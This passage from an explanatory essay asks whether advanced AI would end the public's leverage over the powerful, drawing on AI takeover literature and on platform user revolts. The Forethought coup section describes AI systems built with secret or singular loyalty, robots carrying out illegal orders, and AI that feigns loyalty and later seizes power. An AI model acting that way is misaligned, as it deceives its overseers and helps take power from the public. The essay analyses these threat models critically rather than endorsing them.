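Drago and Laine also consider who would buy what the machines produce. They think companies might rely on ordinary consumers "for a short time," until businesses that sell to the public failed for lack of customers. The remaining companies would sell land, energy, computing power and robots to one another and to governments, and would produce whatever their owners wanted, such as security, luxury or a colony on Mars. Governments would live on taxes from these companies. In 2022, corporate taxes made up only 11.5 percent of the average revenue of states in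 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine suggest watching for a rise in that share as a sign that the curse is taking hold.

In the school example, a state that loses money on education may still provide it because voters demand it. Voting belongs to Drago and Laine's second reason, which can hold even if the first lapses. They reply that people without money struggle to make demands, and that autocrats with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones would have little to fear from a revolt. They are less certain about democracies. They point to Norway, which had strong institutions before it found oil and shared the proceeds widely, and conclude that democracy is probably necessary for avoiding the curse. So even on their own account, the lost return on investment removes a financial reason to provide for people, but a state would neglect them only if they had also lost their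 political influence.

### Soldiers who obey one person

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought research report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about people who seize power deliberately. Such people have always needed helpers. A general who plans a coup has to persuade other officers, and a president who wants to ignore the courts needs officials who will go along. The report's central idea is singular loyalty, which means that an AI workforce is built to obey one person or a small group, who would then not have to win over anybody.

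The scenario depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computer systems, and on robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that these capabilities were "far beyond those we see today," though it considered them plausible within five or ten years. Arendt had made an exception for robot soldiers, and Forethought adds an account of how a democracy might come to build them.

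In one of its illustrations, a military buys AI-controlled robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state, who is commander-in-chief, argues that the robots should follow his orders, which sounds reasonable. The developers train them to obey both him and the law, but in the rush nobody decides which takes priority if they conflict. The robots therefore carry out some illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused. The whole army would not have to consist of robots, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

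Developers could also give AI a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve the army or the public while obeying someone else. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack or manufacture weapons. Berkowitz assumed that a tyrant would still need human programmers, but Forethought expects AI to take over the programming too. If it does, a chief executive could replace engineers who might refuse or report what they saw, then order each generation of AI to build the same loyalty into the next.

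A successful plotter could eventually replace his closest allies with AI too. La Boétie thought a tyrant had most to fear from such allies, so a ruler who no longer needed them would be more secure than any tyrant La Boétie knew of. In the other two arguments, the public loses influence but an elite of owners and officials may keep bargaining among themselves, whereas in this one the elite can also become unnecessary.

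Forethought's scenarios show how such a coup could work but give little indication of how likely it is. Each depends on several safeguards failing, often during a crisis. The report also describes a more conventional route, in which a head of state needs voters until the last stage. He uses exclusive access to AI to win landslide elections with carefully targeted messages, prosecute opponents selectively and dismantle the limits on his office.

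### Whether anyone has to seek power

| | Gradual disempowerment | Intelligence curse | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Firms, governments and audiences choose AI over people, one decision at a time | The powerful no longer earn a return by investing in people | A leader gains a workforce that obeys nobody else |
| Must anyone seek power? | No | No, following self-interest is enough | Yes |
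| Who is in control at the end | Possibly no human | Owners of AI and of scarce resources, and governments | One person or a small group |
| Roles that people lose | Worker, customer, taxpayer, soldier, official, maker of culture | Worker and taxpayer, then customer | Soldier and official, then worker |

The three processes could reinforce one another. According to Forethought, coups would be easier if governments no longer depended on citizens' taxes, since citizens with less economic weight would be less able to resist. But the arguments differ on what would happen to those at the top. In Forethought's scenarios a president or chief executive becomes supreme, while Kulveit and colleagues think even that leader might become a figurehead.

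The main published criticism of gradual disempowerment concerns this difference. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the AI Alignment Forum, a critic accepts that markets and competition could strip most people of influence without anyone plotting it, and considers this a separate route to concentrated power. But the critic sees no reason why presidents and the heads of AI companies would also lose control if their AI systems do what they want. The critic guesses that all humans losing power despite obedient AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disobedient AI.

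In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter who writes as one of the paper's authors replied that it matters whom a government's AI systems obey. If they serve the US government as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever the systems recommend, and no human has much power. If they serve the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would fight that change. The commenter thinks that people who nominally run a large organization often serve it more than they control it.

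Institutions already constrain the people in charge of them, as the commenter says, but they do so largely through subordinates who refuse, delay, leak or resign. AI would remove those subordinates, so a president surrounded by obedient machines might have fewer constraints than any predecessor. It therefore seems easier to see how the public could lose its influence than how a determined ruler could, and most of the case for public powerlessness holds whether or not rulers would keep theirs.

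### What happens to the users

All three works are mainly about workers, soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and contain far less about the users of free online services, who supply data and attention. Kulveit and colleagues briefly mention recommendation algorithms as an earlier step toward addictive content. When Drago and Laine presented *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong, one of them acknowledged that the series covers propaganda and culture only "in passing." Forethought treats persuasion as one of several tools for taking power. None of the three works examines whether a company that makes money by predicting and steering its users would still need them.

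The neglect is surprising, because Zuboff described a partial version of the same change a decade earlier. The Google she described still depended indirectly on the wages that other firms paid, because its advertising relied on consumers having income. The three arguments give a reason those firms might stop paying wages. If Drago and Laine are right about consumers, advanced AI would shrink the consumer economy and end the surveillance capitalism that Zuboff feared would dominate.

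Companies and governments might keep watching and steering people even if they no longer needed most of them. Google, as Zuboff describes it, watches people because it can sell what it learns. A ruler might use phones and cameras to find dissenters before they organized, and he would need most of the people he watched only to stay quiet. If they all stopped using their phones, he would lose some information, but they would also lose their easiest way to find one another. This would hurt him far less than it would hurt an advertising company.

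Zuboff's instrumentarian power could outlast the business that produced it, so the contrast between the two accounts is less neat than it first appears. The ruler in the newer account ignores people because he doesn't need them, but he could still use the methods that the company in the older account developed to steer the people it needed. People would then be easier to steer than they were before the internet, but without the leverage they had when the company needed them.

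There could also be a middle period in which a company or candidate has replaced nearly all of its staff with AI but still needs millions of people as an audience. As long as elections decide who governs, anyone who wants power has a strong reason to influence voters, and the AI persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues tested would make that cheaper.

### Indifference and harm

Owners who no longer need workers lose a reason to help them, but that doesn't give the owners a reason to hurt them. They might still support the workers out of kindness, habit, a wish for admiration or a dislike of disorder. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks for concrete examples of activities that would harm people and that someone would have a strong incentive to carry out. It considers a few, such as ceasing to grow food or polluting on a vast scale, and the incentives don't seem strong.

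Economic growth could let owners support the public with a smaller share of output. If an economy produces $100 and consumers spend $70 of it, paying for all that spending would take 70 percent of the output. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same $70 would be 7 percent of the output, which even fairly selfish owners might be willing to pay.

The calculation assumes that the prices of food, housing and energy stay the same. Kulveit and colleagues think AI might raise them, because companies could earn more by using land and electricity for data centers than for farms and homes. People could then go hungry without anyone wishing them harm. Drago and Laine add that states compete, so a state that spent heavily on its citizens could fall behind one that put everything into AI. Giving up 7 percent of its output might barely affect a state or might cause it to lose a war, depending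 on how intense the competition is, which neither group estimates.

Still, the objection concerns how badly people would fare, not how much influence they would have. People who live on gifts can live well, but they have to accept the giver's terms. Kulveit and colleagues would count even a comfortable population as disempowered if it had no influence.

### Property and votes

People who lose their jobs do not automatically lose what they own. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if wages disappear and AI systems own nothing, all income goes to the human owners of capital. Even if AI systems did earn wages, endless copying could push those wages down to the cost of running the computers. If the systems earned more than that, governments could tax most of it and give the money to people. The paper predicts great inequality among humans, but no general loss of human control.

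A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, apparently the paper's author, replied that investors may struggle to own a share of the whole economy while technology is transforming it, since much of the new wealth may come from firms that don't exist yet. Property and taxes also depend on a state to enforce them, so both proposals make people rely more on the state just as it comes to need them less. To show what can happen to a formal right, the commenter cites His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from offices that collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century. It still collects in the monarch's name, but the monarch has hardly any say in what it collects or how the money is spent.

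Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power gradually and quietly. Charles I of England fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and Louis XVI of France was guillotined. Later British kings gave way peacefully because they knew what had happened to the others. On this view, formal rights keep their value until someone is strong enough to take them away, and the change is hard to miss.

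If that commenter is right about the kings, the history is only partly reassuring. Parliament could take power from Charles because it had money and soldiers. Voters and small shareholders in an economy run by AI would be in the king's position, holding rights against people much stronger than themselves, but they would have no army. Their rights would last as long as those who controlled the AI found it worthwhile to respect them or had no choice.

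Property also protects only those who have it, and the critic agrees that a small fraction of people would own most of the capital. The vote matters more for everyone else, since a majority with a working vote could tax the owners even if it supplied them with nothing. All three arguments therefore need an account of how the vote would stop working. Forethought gives the most definite one, in which a head of state wins elections through targeted influence campaigns and finally replaces the legislature with a body of his own. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in which AI shapes what voters want and writes the laws that carry out their decisions.

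The critic also doubts this part of the argument, because people with money would decide which culture to buy. A commenter replies that culture shapes what buyers want, and gives the example of anonymous X accounts run from India and Pakistan by people with very little money. In the commenter's view, these accounts influence what Elon Musk thinks. If so, the example also suggests that people a billionaire doesn't need can still influence him.

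### Disagreement among the owners

Presidents, generals and company owners compete with one another, although phrases such as "the powerful" suggest a single group with a single interest. A group that is losing may look for allies among the public. British politicians who extended the vote in the nineteenth century often hoped to gain an advantage over the other party.

The critic of gradual disempowerment argues that the small size of this elite is a reason for optimism. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, so perhaps a few dozen people would have to agree to resist competitive pressure. They would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and could ask AI for honest advice. But the critic also makes the best case against this view and finds it more convincing than expected. Real decisions may involve hundreds of officials and executives who distrust one another.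 A country checking whether a rival's AI would keep a promise might have to inspect the AI's code and training data, and the rival would refuse for fear of giving away secrets.

Agreement among the powerful would not necessarily help the public. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, a co-author warned that perfect cooperation between the US and Chinese governments might produce two oligarchies ruling everyone else. Rivalry offers people more hope, but only if they have something to offer a rival. In the past, a faction that won over the public gained soldiers, workers, taxes or votes. If AI supplied the first three, the public could offer an ambitious outsider only votes, which would help only where elections still counted.

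### Too slow to matter, or too late to stop

Another critic in the same discussion thought Drago and Laine relied on economic effects that are weak or slow. This critic expected that if people lose control for reasons other than disobedient AI, coups, propaganda and lobbying would be the cause well before a lack of economic power would. One of the authors replied that coups and lobbying become easier as people's economic role shrinks, and treated propaganda as a separate problem. The reply seems correct about coups and lobbying, but it makes the intelligence curse a contributing cause, and a coup might succeed while most people still had jobs.

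Slowness could also be an advantage. The critic in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that society can study a gradual problem as it develops and use better AI to help respond, whereas a coup may be over before anyone can react. In their reply about selection pressure, Drago and Laine argue that calendar time may be the wrong measure if AI speeds up economic change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues more broadly that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade while legislatures and courts keep to schedules designed for humans.

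Another difficulty is that people have to respond while they still have leverage. If wages rise until shortly before they collapse, as in the model Kulveit and colleagues present, workers would be least alarmed when a strike could still achieve something. By the time the problem was obvious, employers might be able to ignore a strike.

### What the argument has to assume

The argument that advanced AI would free the powerful from the public needs three premises:

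1. Dependence on people used to be a check on the powerful.
2. Advanced AI removes that check in every role where it existed.
3. Nothing else takes its place.

The three works mostly defend the second premise and support the first with fairly brief history. That history matters because AI cannot take away leverage that people never had. Slaveholders needed their slaves' labor, but that need protected hardly any slaves. If most rulers and employers have been more like slaveholders than like Silicon Valley companies competing for engineers, then people's rights come mainly from something other than the need for their labor, and those rights might survive the loss of their jobs.

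The second premise holds only if AI can do the work, replacing people harms the powerful less than a refusal would, and the AI obeys. One commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* argued that AI able to run a whole economy could also build weapons, and that its owners would probably lose control of it. In reply to a similar worry, Forethought says a leader might seize power with AI that only pretended to be loyal, and later lose that power to the AI. The leader would then have escaped his dependence on people only briefly, and the public would be no better off.

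People could keep a good deal of leverage even if the powerful still needed them in only one role. If a government had automated its offices and its army but still drew most of its revenue from taxes on wages, a mass refusal to work or pay taxes would hurt it. But the roles are linked, so people who lost their wages would soon stop mattering as taxpayers and customers.

The third premise is the broadest, since votes, courts, property rights, rival companies, foreign governments and the conscience of those in charge could all restrain an owner who needs nobody. For the coup argument to hold, these restraints need to fail only long enough for one group to take over. The second premise also needs to be true only of the soldiers and officials who could stop the coup, so a coup could happen in a country where most people still went to work.

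## Whether users' ability to leave ever restrained the platforms

Google and Facebook needed users to run their advertising businesses. If that need restrained the companies, they should have made concessions when users left or threatened to leave. Users have revolted often enough since 2006 to test this, and economists have paid people to quit.

### Why so few people leave

One person's departure costs a platform almost nothing. In 2018 Facebook took in $55.8 billion, including about $112 for each user in the United States and Canada, its most lucrative region. If a million Americans had quit for the whole year, it would have lost about 0.2 percent of its revenue. But a person who quits loses touch with friends who stay and loses access to the groups and invitations they share there.

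Many people also think refusal is pointless. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow describe people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They regard this resignation as a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it.

In a survey reported by Fortune (2015), more than 90 percent of 1,500 Americans denied that a discount made it fair for companies to collect information about them without their knowledge. The researchers concluded that many people who seem to be trading their data for benefits have simply given up. But the question was about secret collection, and someone could object to that and still accept an open trade. Joseph Turow's direct measure of resignation is more useful. Reissman's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data* reports that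 Turow classed 58 percent of Americans as resigned in 2015 and 74 percent in a later survey. In the later survey, 77 percent of people correctly answered nine or fewer of 17 true-or-false questions about online marketing, so many would not have known what to refuse.

In the Policy & Internet interview *We aren't "rational actors" when it comes to privacy*, Nora Draper said that feeling powerless can discourage people from acting, alone or together, whether or not companies intend it to. Companies also can't tell resigned users from satisfied ones in their usage figures, so they have no reason to fear that the resigned ones will leave. But resignation is a belief about what refusing would achieve, and people might drop it quickly if refusing became easy.

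### The price of leaving alone

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was $100. The researchers then paid $102 each to a random selection of those willing to leave for that much. Those who left gained about an hour a day, spent some of it with friends and family, and became slightly happier, though they knew less about the news. Weeks after the experiment, their use of the Facebook app was still more than a fifth lower than the comparison group's.

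So people demanded a lot of money to give up something they were slightly better off without. Habit could explain this, but part of the $100 may have been compensation for being left out, since these users left while their friends stayed.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested how much the value users place on a platform depends on other people using it. They ran online experiments with more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023. They first asked users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked the same question, assuming that all the other participating students at the same university had been offered money to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much each student would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants to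 deactivate together.

| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Must be paid $55 | Must be paid $47 |
| Leaving after others have been asked to | Must be paid $39 | Must be paid $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The answers could have real consequences. For the individual offers, the researchers would later draw a sum at random and offer it only to people whose answers implied they would accept it. The campus-wide deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up. Participants in the Instagram survey estimated the chance of that at about 45 percent.

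The first and last rows together give the cost of being left out. The average TikTok user is $24 worse off than if nobody on campus had the app, and quitting alone would make her another $55 worse off. Being the only person without TikTok on her campus is therefore $79 worse for her than being on a campus where nobody has it. For Instagram, the difference is $53.

In the game that Clark, Golder and Golder describe, the company can ignore a student who would lose $55 by leaving, because her threat to leave is not believable. If the students could leave as a group, each would gain $24, so their threat would be believable and they might have considerable leverage.

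The middle row shows why users rarely leave together. Even after hearing that the others had been asked to leave, the average TikTok user still wanted $39 to do the same. News of a boycott would not be enough to make her join, since she would be better off staying while others left. Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by breaking an agreement that would benefit everyone. Boycotters would need some way to hold each other to their promise, such as a union or a law. The price might have fallen further if the students had seen others on campus actually leave TikTok, but the experiment could not test this.

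Who leaves first also matters. The Australian university UNSW (2026) describes a model in which "instigators" join a platform early for visibility and status, and "resistors" join later because the disadvantages of staying away have grown too great. A boycott would presumably spread fastest if the instigators quit, but they have the most to lose.

The sums are uncertain. Only 57 percent of the students who began the TikTok survey, and 46 percent of those who began the Instagram one, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people who already wanted to quit may have been keener to join. In *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that when asked directly, 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the platform, although 60 percent had been willing to pay for a joint deactivation.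 Among Instagram users, 57 percent preferred a world without it and 46 percent had been willing to pay. The size of the trap is therefore unclear, especially for TikTok. Still, only 5 percent of students wanted a world without map apps, so their answers didn't just reflect a general dislike of their phones. Users who wanted the platforms gone most often said they stayed for fear of missing out.

### Beacon and the vanishing vote

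Facebook launched an advertising feature called Beacon on November 6, 2007. When a member bought or rented something from a partner such as Overstock or Blockbuster, Beacon notified the member's friends unless the member clicked a button that appeared for only a few seconds. One man complained that his wife had learned through Beacon about the diamond ring he had bought her.

*Facebook Lets Users Turn Off Beacon* (Boulton, 2007) reports that more than 50,000 users signed a petition by the campaign group MoveOn in nine days. Facebook then made Beacon ask permission before sharing anything, and on December 5 it let members turn the feature off. In Facebook's *Announcement* (2007), Mark Zuckerberg apologized and said the company would not store what partners sent about people who had turned Beacon off.

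Hardly anyone had to leave Facebook to get this change to Beacon. Kirkpatrick (2007), in *About Face(book)*, counted 68,000 people in the protest group, about one in 840 of Facebook's 57 million members, and thought members would be reluctant to leave after working to build their networks. The company's visible losses were among its partners. Overstock withdrew after about three dozen complaints, and Coca-Cola held back. eWeek's *Facebook Lets Users Darken Beacon* argued that Facebook had given way to satisfy its partners, not its users. But ClickZ's *Facebook Defangs Beacon to Appease Privacy-Wary Users* reported that most partners seemed to have changed nothing in the first week of the protest, so this explanation may be too simple.

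The number of protesters doesn't explain the result either. A year earlier, more than 700,000 people had signed a petition against News Feed, which shows members what their friends are doing on the site. Facebook adjusted it and kept it, and users who saw it every day came to like it, making it one of the site's most popular features. Beacon, by contrast, mainly served advertisers. Sarno (2009) reported in *Facebook retires once-embarrassing Beacon advertising system* that Facebook finally closed Beacon under a class-action settlement, which also required it to give $9.5 million to a new privacy foundation.

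In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms in a way that seemed to let it keep users' material even after they closed their accounts. After an outcry it restored the old terms and promised that users could vote on future changes, though a vote would bind the company only if 30 percent of active users took part. That April, about 665,000 of some 200 million users voted, and roughly three-quarters of them supported the new terms Facebook had proposed.

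Later votes went against Facebook. In June 2012 about 343,000 people voted, and 87 percent opposed changes to its privacy rules. In December about 669,000 voted, and 88 percent opposed a package that included abolishing the votes. Facebook had a billion users by then, so a binding result needed almost 450 times that turnout. It adopted both sets of changes. In Hirschman's terms this was voice without exit. Users needed only a few clicks to vote against the changes, and Facebook lost nothing by ignoring them.

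### #DeleteFacebook

The largest call to leave Facebook came in March 2018, when newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of its users without their knowledge. Brian Acton, who had sold WhatsApp to Facebook, joined the calls for people to delete their accounts. In a Pew Research Center survey a few months later, 26 percent of adult American users said they had deleted the app from their phones in the past year, and 42 percent said they had taken a break of at least several weeks.

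Most of these people must have kept their accounts or come back, because Facebook's daily users in the United States and Canada stayed at about 185 million throughout 2018. Its revenue rose by 37 percent that year. Some of those who did leave probably spent more time on Instagram, which Facebook also owned.

Facebook limited what outside developers could collect and made its privacy settings easier to find, but it kept using its own records to sell advertising. The largest direct cost came from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which imposed a $5 billion penalty in 2019. At $112 in annual revenue per user, about 45 million North Americans would have had to quit for a year to cost the company as much. Public anger probably made the FTC's case easier to bring, so users may have contributed to the penalty even though few left.

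### WhatsApp and Reddit

WhatsApp users could leave more easily. In January 2021 the company told them to accept new privacy terms by February 8 or lose access. Many thought, wrongly, that Facebook would be able to read their private messages. Telegram, a rival messaging service, said it gained 25 million users in 72 hours, and so many people joined Signal that it went down for a day.

WhatsApp postponed the deadline to May, ran advertisements explaining the terms, and later dropped its plan to limit the accounts of people who had not accepted them, but it kept the terms. Regulators were also pressing it. Turkey's competition authority ordered it to suspend the change, and India's fined its parent company about $25 million in 2024.

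The revolt grew quickly because people could find their friends on Signal through the phone numbers they already had. This also let them install Signal without deleting WhatsApp, and many seem to have used both. WhatsApp had about two billion users before the revolt and more than three billion by 2025. The revolt is arguably the best evidence that leaving a platform can influence it, since the company changed its schedule within days of users moving, giving them a delay and softer enforcement.

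The Reddit protest of June 2023 was different because the protesters also did unpaid work for the company. Reddit depends on volunteer moderators, who run its discussion communities and remove unwanted posts. Reddit had decided to charge other companies for access to its data, partly to make AI developers pay for the text they trained on. The developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, said the charges would cost him $20 million a year.

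Moderators closed more than 8,000 Reddit communities, most of them for two days. Visits to the site fell by less than a tenth. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, told staff that the company had seen no significant effect on revenue and that the protest would pass. When some communities stayed closed, Reddit warned their moderators that it could replace them, and removed a few. Reddit introduced the charges on schedule, exempting some accessibility apps and moderation tools, and Apollo shut down.

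Reddit had little to fear from a two-day protest with an announced end. Even a longer protest might have failed, because the company controlled the communities and could give them to other volunteers. Replacing thousands of experienced moderators at once would have been difficult, but Reddit only had to replace the few who held out.

### When refusing took one tap

In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask users' permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Until then, users who didn't want to be tracked had to find the setting that turned it off. Measurement firms disagree about how many people allowed tracking, but in most estimates a majority refused.

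Facebook's owner, which renamed itself Meta that year, had campaigned against the change. In February 2022 it estimated that the prompt would cost it about $10 billion that year, more than 8 percent of its 2021 revenue. None of the revolts against the company had cost it nearly as much, although no one had organized the refusals. People no longer had to give up Facebook and their friends there to refuse to be a source of data.

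This result is also evidence in the dispute over resignation. Most people would have tapped "Allow" if they had been content to trade their data for free services. Many who had put up with tracking for years refused it once doing so took no effort, as Draper and Turow's account would suggest.

But the restraint came from Apple, which wrote the prompt and could enforce it on every app in its store. Users gained this check on the platforms because Apple's interests happened to match theirs. Apple also sold its own advertising, and France's competition authority fined it €150 million in 2025 over how it had introduced the system.

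Users' refusal to share their data didn't restrain Meta for long. Its revenue fell by 1 percent in 2022, when it also faced a weak advertising market and competition from TikTok, and then rose by 16 percent in 2023. Meta had spent heavily to rebuild its advertising systems, using AI to make better predictions from what people did inside its own apps. This made up for much of the data it had lost, so the users' refusal cost it less from then on.

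### Boycotts of AI products

The first notable revolts against AI products had mixed results. In April 2025, the language-learning company Duolingo announced that it would become "AI-first" and gradually stop using contractors for work AI could do. In response, users posted that they were deleting the app, but its daily users still grew by about 40 percent over the year to that summer. That growth was at the bottom of the company's forecast range, which its chief executive partly blamed on his own remarks about AI.

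In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Some users were so attached to one of them, GPT-4o, that they threatened to cancel, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, it said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. Users protested again, but OpenAI did not restore the model.

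A broader campaign, QuitGPT, was spreading by then. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* describes it as a decentralized political and ethical protest whose supporters urged people to cancel their subscriptions, delete the app and use other chatbots. The campaign grew sharply at the end of February, after OpenAI agreed to supply the US Department of War. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, had refused the department's terms.

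Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent on February 28 from the day before. Claude reached first place in Apple's US app store. According to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*, the analytics firm Similarweb put Claude's US downloads that week at about 20 times their January level, but cautioned that the dispute may not have been the only cause.

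These figures show that people reacted fast, but not how many left, because a percentage rise in uninstalls can't be turned into a count without the starting number. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) reports that uninstalls rose 413 percent in March from the same month in 2025, and 132 percent in April. The reaction had weakened by April, and some increase was likely anyway because ChatGPT had far more users than a year before. The campaign's count reached 2.5 million signatures, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, but its earlier total of 1.5 million included people who only shared a message or registered on its website.

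Even if all 2.5 million had canceled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, or about 3 percent of its annualized revenue of $20 billion at the end of 2025. Shopifreaks relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed targets for users and revenue, but the user target was for the end of 2025, before the campaign took off. By August 2026 the Business Times put OpenAI's annualized revenue above $40 billion, so any loss from the boycott was small compared with its growth.

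OpenAI kept the contract, but within days it said it would add limits on domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy." Some employees had also objected, so it is hard to say how much the departing users contributed to the concession.

Leaving ChatGPT is easier than leaving Facebook because a chatbot is just as useful to someone whose friends use a different one. A user can switch to Claude in a few minutes without persuading anybody else. Users largely avoid the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues measured, which may be why so many people acted within a day. Their leverage would depend on having a good rival to switch to and on OpenAI still needing their money.

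### A weak check

Users met the first condition for a check because their contribution mattered. Apple's prompt showed that losing only part of their data could cost Meta billions. Users also met the third condition fairly well. Reddit could replace moderators and Meta could replace some of its lost data, but no platform could find another billion people to look at its advertisements or force its existing users to stay.

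Facebook's users nearly always failed to meet the second condition, which is to withhold their contribution together. Fewer than 1 percent of them took part in the Beacon protest or any of the Facebook votes, and most of those who were angry in 2018 kept using the service. Unlike slaves, they faced no punishment for refusing, and only their lack of coordination stopped them from ruining the company.

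Users' ability to leave had only small effects. Companies gave up a feature, a deadline or an old chatbot model when doing so cost them little. No user revolt made a platform stop collecting data or selling advertising based on it. This pattern would be expected if companies compared the cost of meeting each demand with the cost of losing the few users who would actually leave.

Open revolts could understate users' influence, because a company that fears losing its users may drop an unpopular plan before anyone hears about it. Platforms had reason to fear losing them. Kirkpatrick wrote in 2007 that MySpace was larger than ever by most measures and that a new service would find it virtually impossible to take Facebook's users quickly. Within four years MySpace had lost most of its audience to Facebook, and its owner had sold it for about $35 million after paying $580 million for it. Its users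 followed their friends without organizing or demanding anything, so the same pressure that usually keeps people on a platform sped up its collapse.

Facebook's leaders took the danger of users leaving seriously, but they could respond without treating users better. They bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and copied features from rivals they couldn't buy. The risk of losing users restrained the company mainly where there was a rival to switch to, and Facebook could spend its profits on removing that rival.

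Platforms lost more when somebody could act without waiting for millions of users, as the FTC and Apple did. A few dozen complaints were enough to make Overstock act because, as a retailer, it wanted to keep its shoppers. Users often had more influence through such organizations than by threatening to leave. Some of that influence also rested on dependence, since advertisers need customers and elected governments need voters. A platform that no longer sold advertising could ignore Overstock as easily as it ignored its own users' complaints.

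## Whether building AI still needs people's data

Users of a social network have some leverage because the company can sell advertising only while they keep coming back. An AI company also needs people's writing, speech and judgments to train its models, so people might be able to bargain by refusing to supply more.

### An outgrowth of the surveillance business

Some critics regard AI as the next stage of the business Zuboff described. In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, Meredith Whittaker (2024), the president of the messaging service Signal, begins the story in 1997, when the Clinton administration endorsed advertising as the way to pay for the internet and put no limits on surveillance by private companies. Firms such as Google and Meta then collected enormous amounts of data and built the infrastructure to process it. In the early 2010s, researchers found that AI techniques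 from the late 1980s could do new things with far more data and computing power, which these firms already had. The firms hired the researchers and used the techniques to target advertisements and rank news feeds.

Whittaker therefore calls today's AI "an extension of this surveillance business model." She argues that it also makes the surveillance worse, because companies competing to train larger models have another reason to collect data, and the models produce new data by drawing inferences about people. She made the underlying claim in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), which credits the decade's advances mainly to data and computing power held by a few corporations, not to scientific breakthroughs.

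The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group that Whittaker co-founded, extended the argument in its report *Artificial Power*. The report says "there is no AI without Big Tech firms" because they control the data, the computers and most of the routes to customers. New companies rent computing power from these firms. OpenAI began with Microsoft's, and Anthropic made deals with Amazon and Google. Google can also put its own AI model, Gemini, into its widely used search engine. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a chapter of the report, adds that Meta receives a constant supply of free photos and videos from its users and can use AI to link the products in them to advertisements.

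This is a persuasive account of why the same companies keep winning, but it is weaker evidence that they need the public to keep taking part. Three researchers at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that Whittaker treats as the start of the boom. They used two graphics cards made for video games and 1.2 million photos from ImageNet, a collection that academics had gathered from the web and paid online workers to label. They had no records of anyone's clicks. OpenAI and Anthropic later built leading language models without owning a search engine or a social network. They did need other companies' data centers, but people can't deprive those data centers of chips or electricity by leaving Facebook.

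The data was also different. Behavioral surplus, such as a log of what someone clicked, helps predict which advertisement she will click next, but it contains little about how to write a contract or fix a program. Language models learned that from articles, books, computer code and forum answers, which people had mostly written for one another. So AI companies did depend on the public for data, but many of the people who supplied it had never used their products.

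Video fits the critics' account better, because Google owns YouTube. AI Now Institute's *This is where the data to build AI comes from* raises the question of whether Google will let its competitors use YouTube's data. It also quotes Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive director, who warns against thinking of data as a naturally occurring resource. People have to make the data, and in principle they could stop.

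### Where people come in

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Programs called crawlers gather most of this text by copying web pages. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that people had produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032 if current trends continued.

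Developers also pay for archives. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 that the Journal valued at more than $250 million over five years. Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year. That money went to Reddit, not to the users who wrote the posts or the volunteer moderators who kept them worth reading.

A model that has only been pretrained is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. To make such a model useful, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT described in 2022. The contractors wrote sample answers, then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings, then trained the first to give answers with higher predicted rankings. This tiny amount of data from a few dozen people made a great difference. People preferred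 the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

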